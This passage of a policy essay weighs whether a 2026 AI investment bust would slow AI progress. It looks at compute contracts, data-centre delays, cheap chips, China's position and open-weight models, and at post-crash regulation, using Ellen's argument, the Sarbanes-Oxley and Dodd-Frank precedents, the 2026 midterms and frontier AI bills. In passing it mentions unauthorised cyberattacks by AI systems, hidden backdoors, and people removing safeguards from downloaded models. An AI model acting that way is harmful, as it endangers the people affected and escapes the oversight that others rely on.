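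The time-horizon measure also has limits. METR (2026) warns that people can't delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. A model can also be dangerous in some ways without a long time horizon on office-style software work, so a seven-year delay to month-long tasks could leave the risk from some kinds of misuse almost unchanged.

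### AI that speeds up its own development

Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out AI systems improving algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If that happened, a bust would do little to slow AI, so the case for a useful slowdown depends on developers not being close to that point.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. In the past, increasing effective compute by 1% raised capabilities by about 6.5% on the scale they use. They also assumed that a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. On these figures, the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research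 at least 15% more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

For comparison, the researchers used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, even though the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. It suggests that AI progress in 2026 still needed growing inputs from outside, which must be true for a bust to slow it. But the calculation is very rough, and the researchers believe the gain per point is rising. If a bust came a few years later, AI progress might depend less on new chips.

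### Whether extra time would make AI safer

Slower progress reduces risk only if people can use the extra time. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in a Vox newsletter in August 2024 that many people she knew who worried about AI safety hoped for a slower path, which would give them "a little bit more time" to understand the systems and see the effects of using them. She expected developers to keep improving their models fairly quickly even after a bust. *Slowing AI*, a forum post, lists several uses for the time: researchers could do more technical safety work, governments could respond, and developers could accept the extra cost of making a critical system safe.

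Slower progress probably helps institutions most, because laws and inspections take years to set up however good the research is. Cunningham and colleagues expect that if AI accelerates, regulators and courts will fall further behind and safety researchers will have less time to put protections in place. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought, argues that when AI improves slowly, institutions can see a problem before they need the solution, and are more likely to have trustworthy AI systems to help them find it. Forethought thinks this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, above all catastrophes.

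The main objection is that an extra year now may be worth much less than an extra year just before dangerous AI arrives. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who researches the future of AI, counts a general decline in AI funding as one way of slowing dangerous AI. But she also lists the counterargument that people may do their best safety work just before someone builds a risky system, when researchers can study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones and politicians can see the danger for themselves. If so, the best plan would be to get close to dangerous AI quickly and then stop. A bust in 2026 might use up a slowdown that would have been more valuable later.

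Suppose a bust delays AI by a year now, but a rush of investment afterwards shortens the last stage before dangerous AI by six months. If a month of safety work in the last stage is worth twice as much as a month today, the gain and the loss cancel out. If it is worth five times as much, the net loss equals 18 months of safety work today.

There are two good replies. One is that nobody may recognise the last stage in time. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, therefore proposes starting a steady slowdown as soon as possible, so that no one has to judge when to stop. The other is that some work has to start early. In another version of its essay, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Forethought gives the example of building up AI safety research in China, which will probably take a long time. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques, by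 contrast, are most valuable if dangerous AI is close. An early delay could therefore help the slowest work even if it contributed little to the technical research done at the end.

The objection is also weaker against a long bust than a short one. If investors stay away for years, every later stage of development takes longer, including the last. If funding recovered within a year, developers might lose little time in the early stages and none in the last. The delays in building data centres also weaken the objection, because a bust that began in late 2026 would mostly affect new models from about 2028 onward, when researchers would have more advanced systems to study.

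Even a severe bust would give safety researchers far less time than some of them want. The LessWrong post proposes that as much progress as was made in 2025 should take five to ten years. In the worked example, a year's progress takes two and a half years when computing power stops growing, and rivals abroad might not slow down.

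## The view that progress would continue or become harder to control

A bust might do little to stop frontier developers from using computing power they have already ordered. It could also make AI more dangerous without speeding up its development, if cheap chips or the technical lead passed to people who are harder to supervise. And if investment rebounded suddenly after a few years of decline, governments and safety researchers might have less time to react than if it had never fallen.

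### Computing power already on order

In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a market correction would hurt AI companies' valuations more than their research. He expects the largest developers to produce most of the important progress, and thinks they depend less than other companies on the future unfolding in one particular way. Their access to computing power "would get pinched" and hiring would become a little harder, but many of their researchers care more about the work than the pay. Investors had also mostly committed the money for the next few years of construction. He adds that the computing power needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is arguably already planned or being built.

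That last claim can't be checked, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI would take. The claim about commitments is easier to check: *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), the newsletter AIStockWire's tally of signed computing contracts, sorts them by whether the buyer can get out.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | $730 billion | $672 billion |
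| Marked non-cancellable | None | $442 billion |
| Partly cancellable | $42 billion | $218 billion |
| Other, or terms not disclosed | $688 billion | About $12 billion |

The totals include some maximum amounts that the buyers may never reach. The firmest contracts are Anthropic's deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which require it to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic can still leave if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported from an earlier confidential prospectus that about 80% of Anthropic's $518 billion in planned spending was binding. OpenAI's terms could be just as strict, but it has not published them.

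A binding contract doesn't guarantee that the buyer will be able to pay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, well above the company's October run rate of $81 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

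The effect of a cash shortage on research would depend on how severe it was. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. If some customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, so letting researchers use them would cost little extra. In that case the contracts would protect research, much as Leicht expects. But if Anthropic could not pay, it would have to give up computing capacity, probably starting with what it uses for research.

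Suppliers also have to finish the data centres. Oracle said in November 2026 that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This makes Oracle more likely to deliver, but gives investors little evidence about whether OpenAI can pay.

### Cancelled and delayed data centres in 2026

Estimates of how many projects failed in 2026 differ enormously, mostly because the people counting them started from different lists.

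In early 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide for that year was unlikely to open on time. Of at least 16 gigawatts planned, only about 5 were under construction. The other 11 had only been announced, and construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, so most of these projects were delayed rather than cancelled. Some news outlets misreported a later version of the estimate as a finding that companies had cancelled half of US data centres.

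Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, rejected that claim. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centres through satellite images and local filings. They found that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts, and that most of the missing projects had never ordered equipment or secured a grid connection. Over six months, they changed their forecast of the capacity North American hyperscalers would have built for themselves by the end of 2026 by only about 1%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them.

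Knuhtsen and colleagues did find serious delays. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for customers in the first half of 2027, but the researchers expect 2029. The campus is supposed to generate its own electricity from gas, and the pipeline that would supply it has run into trouble with state and federal regulators.

Cancellations rose later in the year. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that by the end of September, developers had dropped at least $260 billion of projects after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that another firm, Relae, found only $64 billion for the same quarter. Heatmap warns that about 40% of projects don't disclose their cost, so estimates can differ widely. In Relae's count, local governments blocked 11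 of the 16 projects and developers withdrew the other five. These figures are therefore better evidence of how strongly neighbours object to data centres than of what a shortage of money would do.

The projects already under construction matter more for Leicht's argument. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), based on satellite images, counts 58 gigawatts under construction in the United States, compared with 65 already operating. Developers started 28% less capacity in the third quarter than in the second, but October was the second-biggest month on record, even though CoreWeave's bonds collapsed that month. In *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026), ABI Research counts 70 gigawatts under construction and expects most of it to go ahead, but considers the 276 gigawatts still in planning to be at far greater risk. Tenants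 also leased a record 18 gigawatts worldwide in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026).

So Leicht seems broadly right about the next two years or so, but starting construction only partly commits an owner to a project. Cleanview counts a project as started once its foundation and steel go up, while the chips and other equipment, which make up most of the cost, come later. An owner that ran short of money could finish the building and leave much of it empty.

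Even if every project opened with all its chips, US capacity would grow by only 89% over perhaps two years. Computing power would grow faster, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, but probably much more slowly than training compute for recent models, which has grown fivefold a year. Progress would continue at a reduced pace, as people who hope for a slowdown also expect.

### Cheap chips from bankrupt owners

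After the dot-com crash, failed telecom companies left behind far more optical fibre than anyone was using. The research firm TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use. Global Crossing, one of the failed companies, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The following year, a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, which valued its equity at about $400 million. Newer internet companies could then move data cheaply over networks that earlier investors had paid for.

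If neoclouds went bankrupt, their lenders might sell AI chips in the same way. Start-ups, universities and criminals could then afford much more computing power. Governments would find it harder to supervise hundreds of small owners than a handful of large ones.

The main reply is that chips age much faster than fibre. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton University, makes this case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. AI chips usually lose their value within a few years as better ones appear, and heavy use wears them out. The fibre sold after the crash lasted for decades. Kshirsagar doubts that "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" would help newcomers challenge large companies that can afford the latest hardware.

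A made-up example shows how cheap an old chip would have to be to compete with a new one. Suppose a new chip costs $30,000, lasts three years and does four times as much work as an old one, and both cost $1,000 a year to run. The new chip then costs $11,000 a year, or $2,750 per unit of work. An old chip with two years left does one unit a year, so to match that cost, a buyer could pay at most $1,750 a year for the chip on top of running costs, or $3,500 over the two years. That is about 12% of the price of a new chip, and the percentage would be lower if the bust also made new chips cheaper.

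Evidence from 2026 shows that old chips can still be useful. Microsoft stopped renting some computing from Oracle, partly because it ran on an older generation of Nvidia chips, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*. But Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026) reports that when other Oracle contracts came up for renewal, customers paid 20% more, mostly for chips at least four years old. A bust might end the shortage behind those prices, but the chips still worked.

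Kshirsagar's reply is therefore a strong answer to the idea that a fire sale would create new frontier developers, but a weaker answer to fears of misuse. Running an existing model, or removing its safeguards, takes far fewer chips than training a new one. A buyer who wants to do either might not care that the hardware is inefficient.

The closest equivalents to fibre are the buildings and their grid connections, which last much longer than the chips. They are expensive to take over and equip, so the likely buyers are companies with plenty of cash. A fire sale of data centres could therefore leave fewer owners in control of them.

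### A shift of the lead to China

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes how a US bust could help China. US developers, short of money, would raise their prices and concentrate on wealthy customers and government contracts. Chinese companies, which have more varied funding, including state money, would sell cheaper models to the customers the Americans had given up, especially in developing countries. Once those countries had built their services on Chinese AI, switching would be expensive. Chatham House also lists security dangers, including espionage, hidden backdoors and kill switches.

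The argument assumed that language models had reached a plateau, but they kept improving in 2026. Its prediction about markets doesn't depend on that assumption, because US companies could run out of money even while their models kept improving.

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them, while the best US models were closed. Seven months is therefore also a rough measure of the gap between closed and open-weight models at the start of 2026.

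A severe US bust could let Chinese developers close a gap of that size in roughly a year. If computing power for training stopped growing in the United States, a year's progress there would take about 30 months by the earlier calculation, so Chinese developers who kept up the old pace would gain about 0.6 months on the Americans every month. If US training compute still doubled every year, catching up would take about 21 months.

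Those estimates assume that a US bust would leave Chinese developers unharmed. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks China is less exposed because its policy aims to use AI in factories, logistics and public services. But she expects a bust to "deflate some froth on both sides". The priorities that protect China also make it less likely to spend heavily on frontier models. Chinese developers need outside money too. Two, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and investors frightened by losses in New York could easily turn against companies like them.

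Chips are the other constraint. Chatham House expects that after a bust the United States might again restrict exports of advanced chips to protect its lead, though smuggling would weaken the controls. Looser controls are also plausible, because a chipmaker that had lost its US customers would press hard for permission to sell to China. Chinese developers also learn from US models and research, so they would probably slow down somewhat once they had nobody ahead of them to copy.

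The spread of open-weight models may matter more for AI risk than which country leads. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. If a bust made cheap open-weight models the usual choice in much of the world, their users would be harder to supervise, even if the models were months behind the frontier.

Chatham House also expects US developers to seek more defence and national security work, because governments are reliable customers. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. More of this work would mean more AI development in secret, where outside researchers and the public have little chance to check it. A military that wanted computing power could presumably also rent it cheaply in a bust, although Chatham House doesn't predict that armed forces would take over idle data centres.

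### If the money came back suddenly

A bust could also delay progress that then happens all at once. OpenAI made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), saying that developing AGI sooner would probably make the transition more gradual because there would be less unused computing power for a sudden jump. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a surplus of computing power can make progress more abrupt.

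Suppose that a bust lasts two years and that each year developers can afford only a third of the previous year's computing power for their largest training run. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, developers are using a ninth of the computing power with algorithms nine times as efficient, so their new models are no better than the old ones. Then investors return, and developers rent as many chips as they had before the bust. Effective compute rises ninefold within months. At the old pace of 15-fold a year, that would have taken

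t = ln 9 / ln 15 = 2.20 / 2.71 ≈ 0.81 years

or about ten months. Regulators who had seen no improvement for two years would face most of a year's progress almost at once.

The jump depends entirely on better algorithms. If algorithms had not improved during the bust, the returning money would only buy models as good as the ones developers already had. If algorithms had become three times as efficient over the two years, instead of nine times, the jump would equal about five months of progress.

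The smaller jump seems more likely, because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. A deep bust would leave more room for a sudden recovery, but researchers would have developed fewer new algorithms to contribute to it.

Developers would also need to get the chips quickly. Many idle chips would be out of date after a long bust, and new data centres need equipment that has long waiting lists. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several major makers of power equipment are booked three to four years ahead and that new factories take two to three years to build. A bust would shorten the queues but might lead manufacturers to cancel those factories. Recovery would be quickest after a short bust, when buildings would be ready and chips still fairly new, but better algorithms would have had little time to accumulate.

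Even in the example with the larger jump, developers take more than two years to make ten months' worth of progress, so AI is still well behind where it would have been without the bust. The danger is that people don't use the slower years to prepare. If governments used them to write rules and train inspectors, a sudden recovery could still be safer than uninterrupted growth.

Better evidence about chips and algorithms could settle much of the disagreement over Leicht's argument and the fear of a sudden recovery, because both are about how fast AI would improve. The arguments about fire sales, China and military contracts are about who would control AI, and they could be right even if a bust slowed progress as much as its supporters hope.

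## The view that a bust would open a chance to regulate

Slower progress would give governments time to write rules, but politicians would still have to pass them against the wishes of some of the world's richest companies. Some people who worry about AI risk think a bust would make that possible.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued for this view in his post *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI* on 11 October 2024. He developed the argument in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* in April 2025.

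### Ellen's case

Ellen expected a crash to leave AI executives short of money, distracted and less able to influence politicians. Journalists who had celebrated the companies would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. For a short time, campaigners who usually lose to the technology lobby could win.

He could think of no better opportunity, apart from a "warning shot" in which an AI system causes or nearly causes a catastrophe. He preferred not to wait for one, partly because people might die. He also argued that an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would be so useful that its developer might keep its investors and political allies afterward.

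Ellen thought AI safety researchers were too insular to win broad support by themselves. He wanted them to join artists, exploited workers, whistleblowers, environmentalists and people fighting deepfakes. These groups object to AI companies for different reasons, but he thought they could agree on several measures:

- limits on computing power
- restrictions on collecting data from the web to train models
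- stronger protections for workers
- product liability, which would make developers pay for harm their products cause
- strict enforcement of existing laws.

In an earlier forum discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), he also suggested premarket approval. Developers would have to design each model for uses they had specified in advance, and independent auditors would vet the safety tests.

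Premarket approval and limits on computing power would do the most to reduce severe harm. Worker protections might do little to reduce it, but a coalition might fall apart without them. Ellen conceded that rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass after a crash, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. He thought broad restrictions could still make general-purpose models hard to develop commercially, whatever people believed about AGI.

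Ellen changed his mind several times about how likely a crash was, with estimates ranging from 40% to more than 80%. He defined a crash as a large reduction in AI investment and a matching fall in AI shares by August 2029, with both lasting at least three months. He lowered his estimate to 40% after Donald Trump's election because he had underestimated how quickly technology executives would gain influence over the US government. Their influence is also a problem for the rest of his case, because a crash may not weaken their lobbying much if they can still reach the president when their share prices fall.

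### Objections from Ellen's readers

Seth Herd, commenting on the 2025 post, complained that Ellen hadn't explained how anyone should use the opportunity. Ellen replied that experienced organisers were still working on a plan, and later proposed funding groups that already campaigned against AI companies so they could expand quickly.

Other readers doubted that the companies would become weak enough. Mitchell Porter said that Google had plenty of money and that OpenAI and Anthropic had rich backers. Knight Lee expected larger companies to buy any developer that failed, and people to keep using AI as before. Vladimir Nesov argued that a crash would hurt cloud companies most, because they need years of use to recover the cost of their data centres, whereas developers can quickly cut their spending on training. He said the crash would also make computing cheap, which might make up for much of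 the developers' lost funding. Ellen called this a solid point that he had forgotten to consider.

Lee also thought that only investors would be outraged, and that they were used to losing money on failed bets. Ellen answered that many other people were already angry, including artists, privacy campaigners and families targeted by deepfakes. But if these people are already angry, a crash would help them mainly by weakening their opponents, and Porter and Nesov disputed that part of the argument.

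Ellen accepted that a crash would not be enough without an organised movement. He also thought restrictions would be easier to win if the rest of the economy stayed healthy, because a general crash would reduce donations to organisers and make it harder for working people to take part. The 2026 sell-off partly met that condition, since by 4 December the S&P 500 had fallen only about half as far as the Nasdaq.

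### How earlier crashes led to new laws

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how US officials choose which issues to act on. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that major change becomes likely when officials see an issue as a problem they should solve, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political moment is favourable, for instance after an election. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. It usually closes soon, because people turn to other issues or believe they have dealt with the problem.

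A bust could make AI regulation politically easier, as Ellen expects. But its most visible harm would be lost money, and Congress might choose proposals that address those losses instead of dangerous AI. Two US laws passed after earlier crashes suggest this is a serious possibility.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 became law more than two years after dot-com shares peaked. It took accounting scandals as well as falling prices to get it through Congress. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding debts off its balance sheet, and in June 2002 the telecom company WorldCom admitted overstating its profits by billions of dollars. Congress passed the final bill a month later, with only three votes against it across both chambers. The act created a board to oversee auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements.

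In 2000 the US markets regulator tried to stop auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audited, but the accounting firms lobbied successfully for a weaker rule. A ban on many of those services became one of the main measures in the 2002 act. This supports Ellen's claim that a discredited industry can lose a fight it had recently won, although fraud did more than low share prices to discredit the accountants.

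The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 became law 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It tightened supervision of large banks and created an agency to protect borrowers. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in 2007. Although Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, the bill got only 60 votes in the Senate, the minimum needed to overcome a filibuster.

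Both laws therefore fit Kingdon's account, and they mainly protected investors, borrowers and the financial system. After an AI bust, Congress would probably look first at circular deals, hidden leases and how long companies assume their chips will last. Better accounting might discourage reckless spending, but it would not make anyone test a model for dangerous abilities.

Still, a law about finance can include measures unrelated to finance. Dodd-Frank required companies to investigate and disclose whether their products contained minerals that might fund armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of Congo. Supporters of that rule had a proposal ready, so they could attach it to a large bill that was likely to pass. Safety advocates might do the same with a rule on reporting AI incidents.

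They could also adapt methods from financial regulation. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed AI charters modelled on the oversight of national banks. Executives would certify their companies' safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, much as they certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan would also ban arrangements such as cross-equity stakes, which would affect some circular deals. But the plan does not define an AI company, and she released it on 1 October, before AI shares began to fall.

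A law passed after a bust can also be weakened later. In 2018, after the banking industry had recovered, Congress freed many medium-sized banks from Dodd-Frank's strictest oversight.

### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships from the Republicans. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure does not show which policies those voters wanted, and Martin notes that high energy prices and the war in Iran also made people angry.

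Local ballot measures are clearer evidence. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres that day and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects. Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, counted 47 measures over the whole year, 46 of which went against developers.

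Some headlines overstated the results. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, described the votes as bans. Voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard did approve outright bans, by 76% and 77%. But many measures elsewhere applied only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or paused construction for a limited period, such as 180 days. Others required public consent for large projects.

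Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that about 77% of the roughly 266,000 votes on local moratoriums favoured restrictions. The voters lived in places where data centres were already controversial, so they do not represent the whole country. But a national survey in August found that 75% of people opposed data centres in their own communities.

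Most of this opposition had little to do with dangerous AI. Jamil Davis, a campaigner in Florida, said that people he visited brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Opponents also commonly raised water, noise and the use of farmland. Someone who opposes a data centre because of an electricity bill might not object if the same models ran in another state.

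The alliance against data centres resembles the one Ellen hoped for, but it won at the polls without a bust, while the industry still had plenty of money. Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group that is itself a party to the dispute, estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

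### How much the limits would slow construction

UBS estimates that pauses put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk, a figure repeated in Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep*. Forecasts of the actual delay are much lower. The research firm Rystad Energy expects data centres with 121 gigawatts of capacity to open in the United States between 2027 and 2030. According to its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), only 16% of the planned capacity that the firm expects to open still needs approval.

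Texas matters most. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause on permits, which Rystad expects to delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasts until September 2027. If the pauses continued for another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, or 4% less.

SemiAnalysis had reached a similar conclusion before the election. It found that more than 300 local moratoriums would probably delay only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most moratoriums stop new applications but leave existing approvals in place. SemiAnalysis did not count the Texas pause on permits that was in effect at the time, and new governors could impose broader ones.

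The limits would therefore slow AI development only slightly, and they place no conditions on what a developer trains or releases. They could also strengthen the largest companies, which already own many data centres.

### Which came first, the fall or the politics

In Ellen's account, a crash weakens the industry and restrictions follow. In 2026 many of the restrictions and proposals came first.

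| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | New York pauses state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year |
| July | Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduce the FRONTIER Act on AI safety |
| 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence |
| 6 October | The Nasdaq closes at its record |
| 3 November | Democrats win Congress and voters back limits on data centres |
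| 5 November | The S&P 500 falls 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5% |
| 19 November | Members of both parties publish an outline of a stricter AI safety bill |

New York's temporary data center moratorium was the first in the country to cover a whole state, according to Getlen (2026, *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*). In September, politicians were already calling for a halt to the most advanced AI development (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). AI shares then fell on 5 November, partly because investors expected tighter limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

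Supporters of AI safety rules mostly gave reasons unrelated to share prices. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) emphasises unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems and a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Rep. Whitesides's office presented a bill on self-improving AI as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. On 19 October, two weeks before the election, Hashim wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the policy window already "feels wide open".

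The sell-off may have made some politicians bolder in November, but it can't explain proposals from July or September. Even the autumn's largest corporate scandal, over reports that restricted Nvidia chips might have reached China, led members of both parties in Congress to push for a different remedy, tighter export controls. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, the details of the scandal influenced which rules lawmakers wanted.

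### The bills on frontier AI

By 4 December, members of Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
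|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act grew out of the outline Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, which resembles one of Ellen's proposals. Its power to limit capability growth could in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

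None of the three proposals would override stricter state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have put a three-year block on state laws on the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Politicians became willing to support tougher rules within a few months, but this shift began before the worst of the sell-off.

Sanders and Casar would go much further. Their bill would stop companies from training or modifying systems above 10²⁵ computing operations until a new government department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would also ban superintelligence entirely.

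These proposals conflict with Ellen's concession that rules about AGI would be harder to pass. He imagined a crash after AI had disappointed people, when warnings about powerful systems would sound foolish. In 2026 models kept improving and caused alarming incidents, so politicians had more reason to take such warnings seriously. He could still be right if a later bust came after capabilities had stalled.

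In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and several proposals, but political conditions were only partly favourable. Even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy, had joined the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act.

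Morgan Stanley's policy strategist had expected the elections to set up possible legislation in 2029, not a federal pause before then, according to Freedom Bunker's *People, Power And Politics* (2026). Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, was more hopeful and told AP that the next Congress had "real dealmaking potential". Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that a divided government can still pass a strong law. In 2002 the Democrats controlled the Senate while the Republicans held the House and the presidency, but WorldCom's admission made opposition very hard to defend. A serious AI incident or fraud exposed by a bust might have a similar effect.

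AI companies also kept their influence during the sell-off. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that Hashim considered weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter rules, possibly including making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei's outline could help a law pass, but it also gives a large role in designing that law to a company it would regulate.

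Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not apply for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. State laws would matter more in the meantime. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

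### Safety conditions on public money

A bust could also give governments a way to obtain safety commitments without regulating every developer. If an AI company asked for a public loan or guarantee, officials could require it to give government evaluators access, report dangerous incidents and delay risky training runs. A company close to default might accept terms it would otherwise lobby against.

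Governments have used this kind of leverage before. In 2008 Congress limited executive pay at banks that took rescue money, and in 2020 it barred large companies that took certain pandemic loans from buying back their shares until a year after repayment. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would attach conditions to tax benefits for data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those conditions concern efficiency and sustainability, but a similar bill could require companies to test their models.

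Such conditions would reach only the companies that needed help. Google might train a more dangerous model than a rescued developer, yet have no reason to accept the terms. The government would also have to decide in advance what it wanted. If a large company were days from default, officials who feared a recession might lend first and leave the safety terms until later, when the company no longer needed to agree to them.

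## The view that governments would protect the industry instead

A government that fears a recession might give AI companies money and ask for nothing in return. People who expect this argue that economic growth, retirement savings and tax revenue have all come to depend on AI spending, so politicians avoid rules that might reduce it. A bust would make politicians more protective, because voters would already be losing jobs and savings. They might then see a rule that delayed a few data centres as reckless, even if they might have tolerated it during a boom.

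Economists can measure how much the economy depends on AI, but showing that this dependence changes policy is harder, because officials who favour the industry also talk about competition with China, and some would oppose new rules regardless of the economy.

### How much of US growth came from AI

In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. This investment was only 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

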